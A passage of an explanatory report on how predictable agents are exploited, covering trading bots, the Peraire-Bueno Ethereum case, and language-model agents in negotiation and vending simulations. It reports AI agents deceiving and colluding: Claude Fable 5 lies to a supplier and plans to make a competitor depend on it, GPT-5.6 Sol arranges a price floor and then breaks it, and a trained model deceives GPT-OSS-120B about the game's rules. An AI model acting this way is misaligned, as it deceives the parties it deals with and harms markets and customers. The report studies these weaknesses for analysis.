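A predator can also cause the forced sale. If the fund's lender will demand repayment once the price reaches 97, the predator can sell 3,000 shares to push the price down to that level. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that triggering a crisis can be profitable, and that the crisis can spread to other traders as their holdings lose value. One of their examples is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 while other firms reportedly sold the same assets it needed to sell.

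The fund is exploitable because it is in debt and others know it. Better forecasts would not necessarily help, since the fund may understand exactly what is happening and still be unable to prevent it. A trading program with a fixed rule to sell after a certain loss has a similar weakness, even without debt. An opponent who discovers the rule can push the price to the level that triggers a sale.

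### Baiting trading bots on Ethereum

Some trading programs exploit other people's predictable trades and can become victims themselves. On Ethereum, a public network for cryptocurrency transactions, anyone can see many of the trades that are waiting to go through. Bots look for large purchases among them and place their own trades before and after, which is called a sandwich trade.

Suppose a token costs 100, and its price rises by 1 for each token someone buys and falls by 1 for each token someone sells. A user wants to buy ten tokens, which would cost about 1,050. A bot buys ten first for 1,050, which raises the price to 110. The user then pays 1,150 for ten tokens, which raises the price to 120. The bot sells its ten tokens for 1,150 and makes 100, the same amount the user overpaid.

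The bot depends on the user's purchase coming between its two trades. If a sale of ten tokens came there instead, the price would fall from 110 back to 100. The bot would then get only 950 for tokens that had cost it 1,050. The seller would receive 1,050, instead of the 950 they would have received without the bot.

US prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of arranging such a reversal in April 2023 and making about $25 million in 12 seconds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the brothers had planned for months and studied how the victims traded.

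Ethereum adds transactions in batches called blocks. The bots sent their sandwich trades to users called builders, who assembled possible blocks. An intermediary called a relay passed these on to a validator, the user whose turn it was to propose the next block. The validator was supposed to commit to a block by signing a summary before the relay revealed the transactions in it. This kept validators from looking at other people's trades and changing them.

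The brothers' lawyers set out the prosecution's account in their *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024):

1. The brothers proposed eight "lure" transactions, expecting the bots to build sandwich trades around them.
2. The bots did so, committing about $25 million to buy tokens that they planned to resell immediately.
3. The brothers, acting as validators, sent the relay a false signature. Because of a software flaw, the relay revealed the contents of the block anyway.
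4. They let the bots' purchases go ahead but replaced the lures with sales of the same tokens from their own holdings.
5. The bots could not complete their final sales and kept tokens that were "effectively worthless".

The first two steps clearly show an opponent choosing a situation that the victim will handle predictably. But the lures may not have been enough on their own. Prosecutors said that the bots' purchases were supposed to go through only if the lure came immediately afterwards, followed by the bot's sale. The defence pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the claim that the purchases went through anyway. The brothers' profit depended on using the flaw in the relay to see the block and change it, which resembles a break-in more than a trade. Developers have since fixed the flaw, as Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots* notes.

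Traders had baited sandwich bots before. The defence lawyers cited a 2021 news report about someone who made $250,000 by "poisoning" them. That trader created a token that worked normally for its owner but gave other buyers only a tenth of what they paid for. The token also reported that the bots had received the full amount, so the trader's profit relied partly on false data.

### The acquittal

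Prosecutors originally charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, each of which carried a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, lists a fourth charge, conspiracy to receive stolen property.

The defence argued that the brothers had never made a false statement to the bots' owners or dealt with them, and that the bots had lost money on trades their owners had programmed them to make. It also argued that Ethereum had no terms of use prohibiting the brothers' conduct and that anyone could inspect the software. The lawyers added that nobody could have expected a fraud charge for thwarting bots that themselves profited at ordinary users' expense.

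One dispute was whether a lure is a kind of promise. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that prosecutors called it deceptive to switch the bait from a purchase to a sale. A defence lawyer replied that the lures contained no promise that the transactions would stay in a particular order. At the 2025 trial, the defence compared the brothers' actions to stealing a base in baseball, according to Unchained. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial.

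On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, ruling that prosecutors had failed to show any material misrepresentation, which a wire fraud conviction requires. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that the false data the brothers sent was not material because it had no effect on how the relay behaved. Clarke also noted that the trades did not take place on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

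Clarke did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or broken some other law, so the ruling gives traders only limited protection. The same conduct could be illegal on a regulated exchange, where a court might ask, as the Norwegian judges did, whether the trades gave a misleading impression of demand.

Toon reports that Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited a cryptocurrency platform called Mango Markets in 2022. Eisenberg bought large amounts of a token to raise its price, then borrowed against his holdings, which the platform's program valued at the inflated market price. A court overturned his convictions in 2025 on similar grounds. His method was closer to the one used against Timber Hill, because he moved a price with real purchases and then profited from a program's automatic response.

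### Warnings about trading programs that learn

In all these cases, people worked out how a victim would react. Regulators have begun to consider whether trading programs could learn to work out one another's reactions in the same way.

The Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, discussed this in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). Firms already used older machine-learning techniques to improve the predictions behind their trading. The committee saw no sign that programs using advanced AI to trade autonomously were in widespread use, but thought they might be in future.

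One concern is that firms using similar models may hold similar investments and all sell at once when prices fall, making the fall worse even if nobody exploits the models. Trading programs have already set off a chain reaction, in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US investigators found that it began with one firm's automated sale of futures, according to Information Age. Other programs responded by selling too, and share prices fell sharply before recovering.

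The committee also warned that advanced trading programs might "identify and exploit weaknesses" of other firms in ways that cause or amplify large price movements. According to the news report *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, it was concerned that a program could learn that its profits rise when markets are under stress, and then act to make such stress more likely. It also thought such programs could make collusion or other manipulation easier.

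Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model shows how a program that learns by trial and error could come to exploit other traders' predictable sales. The program might learn to sell just before certain traders do because it earns more that way. It could then learn that its own sales can trigger theirs. All this could happen without data on the traders' loans or loss limits, and without anyone at the firm intending it. The people in charge might also be slow to recognise it. In a 2024 survey cited by the Bank of England, about half of the responding firms had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used.

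Laws that depend on a trader's intentions could be difficult to apply to a program that learned to trigger forced sales through genuine trades. The European rules in the Timber Hill case focus on the effect of a trade, partly because lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove. Norway's Supreme Court noted that a trader can manipulate a market under those rules without meaning to. A US wire fraud case, by contrast, requires both a misrepresentation and an intention to defraud, and the program's trades might involve neither.

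The committee warned of a possible future risk and did not report any case in which a trading program had learned to exploit another. It planned to monitor the risk through surveys and discussions with firms before deciding whether further safeguards were needed. The Timber Hill case gives some reason to take the possibility seriously, because two people trading from home found a profitable weakness after only a few trades, and a program could test many more patterns.

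## Can opponents exploit agents built on language models?

A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on text decides what to do next, for example which message to send, what price to offer or when to pay. Companies have begun to use these agents to shop, sell and negotiate. An opponent can study an agent the way the Norwegian traders studied Timber Hill's program, by trying a few things and watching how it reacts, and can usually do so in plain English.

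Developers also train language models to be helpful and to give people what they ask for. This suits an assistant better than a negotiator.

### Training an opponent against GPT-OSS-120B

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained an opponent to exploit a language model in a game they call Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. A round has four steps:

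1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other.
2. Each player sends the other a message, which may be true or false.
3. Both ask for between 0 and 10 coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.
4. The game reveals both hands and both requests.

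If two players are honest and always give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand, each earns 100 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5. A player can guarantee itself an average of at least 27.5 by always asking for ten, because it then gets at least five coins every round.

The victim was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The opponent was a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its own payoff while the victim stayed frozen. The opponent did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and from then on its payoff rose as the victim's fell. The result is an average of three training runs.

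The opponent sometimes won coins by misstating the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, although it had the information it needed to spot the error. In an example that Piche and colleagues examined, the model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address whether the other player might be deceiving it.

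The same training worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, after about 150 steps. This was a single run, which took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in OpenAI fees. Both victims used their low reasoning setting, and a victim that reasoned longer might have noticed the false claim.

### Why Advantage Alignment held up

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that had previously worked on small neural networks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which here means how much better the rest of the game went than in other games with the same hands. Let A_t be the agent's own advantage in round t and B_t the other player's. Advantage Alignment replaces A_t with

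A_t + βγ · B_t · Σ γ^(t−k) A_k

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, a number just below 1, makes older rounds count less.

Suppose the agent lets the other player have the coins, so B_t is positive. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is also positive, and training makes the concession more likely. If the agent has been doing badly, perhaps because the other player keeps taking too much, the sum is negative and training makes the concession less likely. The agents learn something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating with players who cooperate and punishing those who don't.

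The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cooperative ones learned to maximise the two players' combined payoff.

| Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
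| Advantage Alignment and itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent facing a cooperative one earns only 0.7 more than it would by cooperating, but the victim loses almost two-thirds of its payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning will still train an agent to take the extra 0.7, because it ignores the harm to the victim. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earns 30.0, well below the 41.6 that Advantage Alignment agents earn with each other. When Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them, the opponents learned to cooperate, because cooperating gave them the highest payoff.

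An agent with fixed weights can still resist exploitation, because its behaviour can depend on how the other player has treated it. Simply instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat did not work nearly as well in this game.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, which are hard to exploit but miss most of the benefit of cooperation. All three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. The researchers tested the frozen agents against only one kind of learner and did not prove anything about the worst case.

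### Buyers that take the first offer

Trust-and-Split needed a trained opponent. In a market, a business may be able to profit from a language-model buyer just by answering quickly.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Agents acting for customers search for restaurants or contractors, ask about prices and services, receive offers and pay for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase satisfies a customer only if it includes everything the customer wanted, and the agent is instructed to find this at the lowest price.

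Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. In the weakest case, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate the overall advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. They conclude that businesses would gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell.

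A customer who takes the first offer loses nothing if later offers are no better, so these percentages don't measure the loss. A related experiment suggests the loss can be large. When each search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues think agents with more choices contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them. But most of the models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, so some of the loss probably came from contacting the wrong ones.

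Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors, but in some cases it, like some other models, still always accepted the first offer without waiting for a second.

The stronger models did better when they saw all their options at once. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses in a list about equally often. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) found a similar pattern in hotel bookings after giving 28 models 3,600 choices based on 179 real New York hotels. Five small or older models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list would control almost all their bookings. The other 23 considered the hotels themselves to at least some extent.

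Position may still bias agents' choices when lists are longer. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a test in which shopping agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

### Learning what a buyer will pay

A language model that reads every option before buying can still have predictable preferences. Kireyev fitted a statistical model to each language model's bookings to estimate how it weighed price against quality. For a room at about $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model from the same family, would pay $500 more. On the same tasks, the rooms GPT-5.4 booked averaged $247 a night, compared with $393 for Phi-4 Mini.

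A hotel could use such estimates as a victim model. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B hardly reacted to price below about $200. A hotel that recognised that one of these models was booking could probably raise the price of a $150 room to nearly $200 without losing the booking. The traveller would pay the difference without having expressed any preference that justified it.

Sellers can also influence a model's choices through the wording of their listings. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence in a product listing is worth. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the sentences looked about equally powerful, because with each one the model chose the product at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed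 to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For a $100 pair of headphones, the strongest sentence was worth about $21 to the seller.

A product that "9 out of 10 buyers" kept could command one of the largest premiums over one that "1 out of 10 buyers" returned, although both descriptions state the same fact. This is a clearer error than paying more for a best-seller, which may be reasonable because popularity can be a sign of quality. A seller can exploit this error without making a false statement.

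The researchers ran the full set of tests only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but popularity claims also affect newer models. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced the accuracy of shopping recommendations by 18.5% to 24.5% in every model tested.

### Opening offers and stronger bargainers

Negotiating agents also tend to let the opening offer set the terms, a habit similar to taking the first offer. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents bargain over several issues at once. Agents given information about the other side's preferences understood it accurately and early but did not reliably get a better deal. They often conceded what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much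 less on what each side valued.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found the same effect in simulated trading. The first offer influenced even agents on the opposite side of the market, who were free to start from a very different price. An opponent may therefore be able to do well against many agents just by opening high.

Without further training, language models don't seem to fully exploit such openings. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested agents bargaining over ordinary goods when one side knew more than the other, and found that the better-informed agents exploited their advantage less than game theory predicts. Reinforcement learning made a small model, Qwen3-8B, a stronger but less honest bargainer. When both sides trained together, the results favoured the seller, and the two sides earned less in total than the untrained agents had.

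Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real belongings. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and had its model Claude interview each one about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated for them without further human involvement. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The company ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

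People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Opus may be the better bargainer in general, so these results don't show that it found and exploited particular weaknesses in Haiku. But the survey suggests that a person whose agent does have such a weakness could lose money for a long time before finding out.

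### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Anthropic's employees also tried to exploit an agent. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages.

Customers soon learned they could get discounts by asking. Claudius handed out many discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

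Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. Customers could take the bargains without any special plan, like homeowners accepting an iBuyer's overpriced offers. The shop failed to make money overall, and its steepest loss came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The agent now had better records of its costs and had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. The unprofitable weeks mostly disappeared. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most useful changes it made.

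A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less helpful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price and profit from the difference.

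The improvement is hard to attribute to the new models alone, because the tools and instructions also changed and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* found new ways to get things for free when Anthropic let them run their own trial.

### Have newer models lost these habits?

Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the current version includes adversarial suppliers and averages each model's results over five runs.

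Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, after finding that it contributed to misbehaviour. This probably explains some of the difference between the two models. Andon Labs suspected that memory was also a problem, because at its maximum reasoning setting Opus 4.8 filled its working memory more often and had to condense its notes. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7.

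Other recent models have exploited their competitors or suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

In July 2026, Andon Labs had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 run competing drinks machines. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of how Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 a drink, then cut its own price to $2.14. All three paid $1.50 a bottle, so if they had split 300 daily sales equally at $2.15, each would have made $65 a day. If every customer had then switched to the cheapest machine, Sol would have made $192 a day until the others reacted.

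The trick worked only because Sol could expect the others to keep their word for a while. Sol still did not win overall. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

In the 2026 results, stronger models no longer pick whatever comes first in a short list, but opening offers and claims that an option is popular still influence them. A new version can also be worse at bargaining than the one it replaces.

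### One weakness, many copies

Thousands of businesses and customers may use agents built on the same model. These agents share identical weights, so they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. An opponent can search one copy for a weak case and then use it against the others. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B or pay to query GPT-5 nano, so an opponent can get something close to the gray-box access that the Go researchers had to KataGo.

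An opponent can also justify spending more to find a trick when it works on many copies of the same model. Suppose an opponent spends $500 finding a trick that earns $2 per deal. If it has only one victim, who catches on after 20 deals, the opponent loses $460. If it can use the trick once on each of 10,000 agents, it makes $19,500. Each agent is tricked only once, so remembering past losses wouldn't protect the agents unless they shared what they had learned. Each owner would see one slightly worse deal, and the people in Project Deal missed much larger differences.

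A second copy of the model makes a poor supervisor for the same reason. Anthropic found that the agent acting as the shop's chief executive had many of Claudius's blind spots, and noted that both agents ran on the same model. In its report on the first phase, the company had warned of wider disruption if agents built on similar models "tend to go wrong for similar reasons".

Some weaknesses, such as the preference for the first offer and the effect of popularity claims, appear in models from different developers. Others have to be measured separately for each model. Kireyev found that two models from the same developer were no more alike in their preferences among hotel brands than two from different developers. A seller who raised prices for GPT-5.4 because GPT-5.4 Nano had paid the higher prices would probably lose bookings.

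Two copies of the same model can behave differently if their owners give them different tools or procedures. Claudius, for example, stopped quoting careless prices once it had to look up costs first. Instructions about attitude seem to matter less, judging by the agents told to bargain aggressively in Project Deal.

A developer can fix a weakness in every copy of a model at once by releasing a new version. An update can also make every copy easier to exploit, as happened between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

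## Does exploitation get easier as agents and systems grow more complex?

The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is only one case. Manheim makes two general claims about complexity and exploitation that seem at first to conflict.

### Manheim's two claims

Manheim argues that a reward function, the scoring rule an agent tries to satisfy, is more likely to be exploitable when the surrounding system is complex and the agent and its reward function are simple. He adds that exploitation by other agents "seems to follow the same pattern", because opponents with more accurate models will manipulate simple agents.

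Later in the paper, he writes that many of the failures he describes are "more problematic for agents with a higher degree of sophistication". He expected the fairly rudimentary agents of the time to do little damage, but thought the problems would grow as more complex systems came into use.

Both claims can be true if the first is about how often an agent is exploitable and the second is about how much harm follows. Suppose an opponent can exploit a simple trading program on 20% of days and a sophisticated one on 2%, and takes a tenth of the money traded on those days. The simple program loses an average of $20 a day if it trades $1,000 a day, while the sophisticated one loses an average of $200 a day if its owners trust it with $100,000 a day.

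The second claim also extends beyond exploitation to all of Manheim's categories, including accidental steering, which needs no hostile party. Powerful agents can optimize harder, so they may cause more accidents without being easier to exploit.

Manheim offers no measurements for either claim. For the effect of a complex system, he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which discusses agents that find loopholes in their own reward functions without an opponent's help. *Concrete Problems* predicts that such loopholes will be more common in complex environments, and also with complex agents, because longer programs have more bugs. The prediction about complex agents is the opposite of Manheim's claim about simple ones.

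A very simple agent can also be impossible to exploit, such as one that plays each sign in rock-paper-scissors with equal probability. Any agent, simple or sophisticated, is in danger when its task is more complicated than its model of the task. Manheim's general argument depends on this mismatch, since he reasons that an agent can't fully control a system more complex than its model of that system.

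"Complexity" can refer to at least five things here:

- the number of possible situations
- how much of the situation the opponent controls
- the victim's capability
- the gap in capability between opponent and victim
- the number of parties involved

### A victim that picks the best-looking option

Manheim's Model 3.1 is a small mathematical example of adversarial optimization. Each option has a true value x, but the victim sees only an estimate

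X ~ Normal(x, σ²(y))

The estimate is right on average, but it has a random error whose standard deviation, σ, depends on y, a feature of the situation that the victim ignores. The victim tries to reach a high x, and the opponent tries to keep it low. The opponent observes both X and y, so it can steer the victim towards situations where the errors are large.

Suppose the victim picks the best-looking of ten options that are all worth 0, and σ is 1. It will pick the option it overestimates most. Smith and Winkler, who named this effect the optimizer's curse, calculated that the overestimate averages 1.54 (reproduced in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). If the opponent steers the victim to a situation in which σ is 5, the average overestimate is five times as large, or 7.7.

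For 100 options, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average distance of 5.015 between the highest and lowest of 100 random draws. The errors are symmetrical, so the highest is on average half that distance, or about 2.51, above 0.

| Number of options | Overestimate when σ is 1 | Overestimate when σ is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

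Larger errors do much more harm than extra options. Going from 10 options to 100 raises the victim's overestimate of its pick by about 63%. A victim with σ of 1 would need to choose among roughly 90 trillion options to overestimate its pick by 7.7. A complex system helps the opponent mainly by containing some situations that the victim judges very badly, provided the opponent can reach them.

When every option is worth the same, the victim loses nothing by overestimating one unless it has to pay for its choice. If it pays what it thinks the option is worth, it loses the full overestimate of 1.54 or 7.7.

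Options usually differ in value, and this makes it easier to choose well in ordinary conditions. Ben-Haim's notes include a case with three options worth −1, 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the victim picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its pick by 0.22. If we rescale the same table for a σ of 5, the victim picks the best option 42% of the time and overestimates its pick by 3.3, 15 times as much. The opponent's steering therefore makes more difference when the options differ in value than when they are identical.

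The opponent can do still more damage if it also knows which options are bad. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the victim values it correctly, while nine others are worth 0. If the victim's errors on those nine have a standard deviation of 1, it picks the good option 21% of the time. If the opponent raises that standard deviation to 5, the victim picks the good option 0.7% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose at random.

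Errors that go in the same direction are less harmful. If a victim overestimates every option by the same amount, it still picks the best one. The effect also disappears if the victim knows how unreliable each estimate is and allows for it. For instance, if true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess is

X / (1 + σ²)

This is half the estimate when σ is 1 and 1/26 of it when σ is 5. The victim in Manheim's model can't make this correction because it ignores y.

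A victim can become more capable without correcting this weakness. Suppose its usual σ falls from 1 to 0.5, but σ is still 5 in some rare situations. With ten options, its ordinary overestimate falls from 1.54 to 0.77, but the opponent can still raise it to 7.7 by choosing those situations. The victim's owners see a better model and may trust it with more money. This is one way both of Manheim's claims could be true.

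### Do larger games contain more weaknesses?

In rock-paper-scissors, every sign loses to another, so the three signs form a cycle. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that complex games contain enormous cycles of this kind. The paper measures a game's complexity by how much information the players can send each other through their moves while either side can still win or lose.

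In the proof, each player uses its opening moves as a code to identify its strategy, and then the player designated to lose does so on purpose. If each player can send n bits this way, about 2^n strategies are possible, and the researchers can choose which beats which, including arranging them in one long cycle. Noughts and crosses allows 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Ten minutes of the computer game *StarCraft* allow at least 36,000 bits.

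These cycles show how large the space of strategies is, but little about how easy real players are to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play strategies that deliberately lose when given a signal. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't allow such signals, but a player who favours rock is still easy to exploit.

Czarnecki and colleagues expect cycles to be most common among strategies of medium skill and rare among the strongest and weakest. A drawing of this pattern looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. They found the shape in nine games, using strategies produced by computer programs.

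*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) found a similar pattern in over a billion games between people. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and became less common at higher ratings. How two players' styles match up therefore matters more among average players than among strong ones, where the better player usually wins.

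KataGo's defeats show that even the strongest programs can be exploited. In the simplest version of Czarnecki and colleagues' theory, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle must fit inside a single layer. Novices beat the ring-building program, which beats KataGo, which beats novices, so all three would have to share a layer. By this definition, KataGo is not near the top, despite its superhuman results against ordinary players.

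Records of ordinary games may not show this kind of weakness, because nobody plays the exploiting strategy until someone finds it. Czarnecki and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can produce very weak strategies that still beat a particular target, and mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the computer game *Dota 2*.

The size of a game does matter in another way, because the more situations there are, the more the victim's model has to leave out. This happened with the poker programs that solved a simplified game and lost heavily in the real one. But a larger game also gives the opponent more to search through to find the weak cases, and the opponent still has to reach them.

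### How much of the situation does the opponent control?

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues tested whether an opponent does better when it controls more of what the victim sees. They compared two versions of simulated sumo wrestling. In the humanoid version, 24 of the victim's inputs described the position of the opponent's joints. In the version with four-legged, ant-like robots, only 15 did. The opponent won much less often in the ant version. Bui and colleagues later had similar trouble with ant wrestlers, although their methods did well with humanoid ones.

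This is weak evidence about the number of inputs, because it compares only two kinds of body, and a four-legged robot is also harder to make fall over than a two-legged one. Results also varied a lot between humanoid victims, even though the opponent always controlled 24 numbers. The opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of rounds, but the opponent won only 62% and 45% of rounds against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

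There is better evidence that the opponent has to use its control deliberately. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all. Their behaviour was unfamiliar too, but they won less than 1% of the time in sumo and in the game where a runner has to get past a blocker. As goalkeepers in a penalty shootout, they won 30% to 50% of the time. In the first two games at least, unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the victims.

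The experiment that hid the blocker from the runner gives some support to Manheim's claim about sophisticated agents. The runner's win rate fell from 53% to 22% when it couldn't see an ordinary blocker, but rose from 14% to 99% when it couldn't see the blocker trained to exploit it.

If a share q of games is against the exploiting blocker, the sighted runner wins 0.53 − 0.39q of all games and the blind runner wins 0.22 + 0.77q, so the blind runner does better once q is above about 27%. More information would never hurt an ideal reasoner, which could ignore anything unhelpful, but the runner's network had not learned to do this.

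The extra sense made the runner better at its job but also gave the blocker a way to confuse it. But the calculation assumes the blocker doesn't change its strategy. A blocker trained against the blind runner might find another method, such as tripping it.

### Does a more capable victim lose less?

More training can make a victim harder to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. For this test, they used a version in which three players each receive three digits between 1 and 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands. Each bid must be higher than the last, and the round ends when the others challenge a bid and the bidder stands by it. If the bid is correct, each of the others pays the bidder 1. Otherwise, the bidder pays each of them 1.

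The researchers saved copies of Solly at different stages of its training and trained new opponents to exploit each one. Each opponent played against two identical copies of Solly. Against copies with only 10,000 steps of training, the opponents won about 1.0 per round on average, out of a possible 2. Against copies with much more training, they won only about 0.25. The results were similar in all three seats.

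The true exploitability could be higher than 0.25, because the opponents all had the same training budget of a million steps and a stronger Solly may have been harder to learn against. In Timbers and colleagues' Go experiments, an opponent that seemed to win only 40% of the time reached about 90% with better training. But when Dewey and colleagues tried an opponent with a larger network, it won no more than the standard one.

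The bidding in this game can lead to about 10^17 different states, too many to practise one by one, but a victim can still become much less exploitable. By contrast, the agent that Timbers and colleagues trained on the much smaller game of Leduc poker remained about as exploitable as random play. One likely reason for the difference is that Solly learned through a form of self-play designed to approach an equilibrium, although the guarantee covers only two-player games.

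Making a model larger is a less reliable protection. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested language models with about 8 million to 14 billion weights on tasks such as recognising spam. An automated attack added a short string to each input to make the model give the wrong answer. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against one model than against another model less than a fiftieth of its size. On a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

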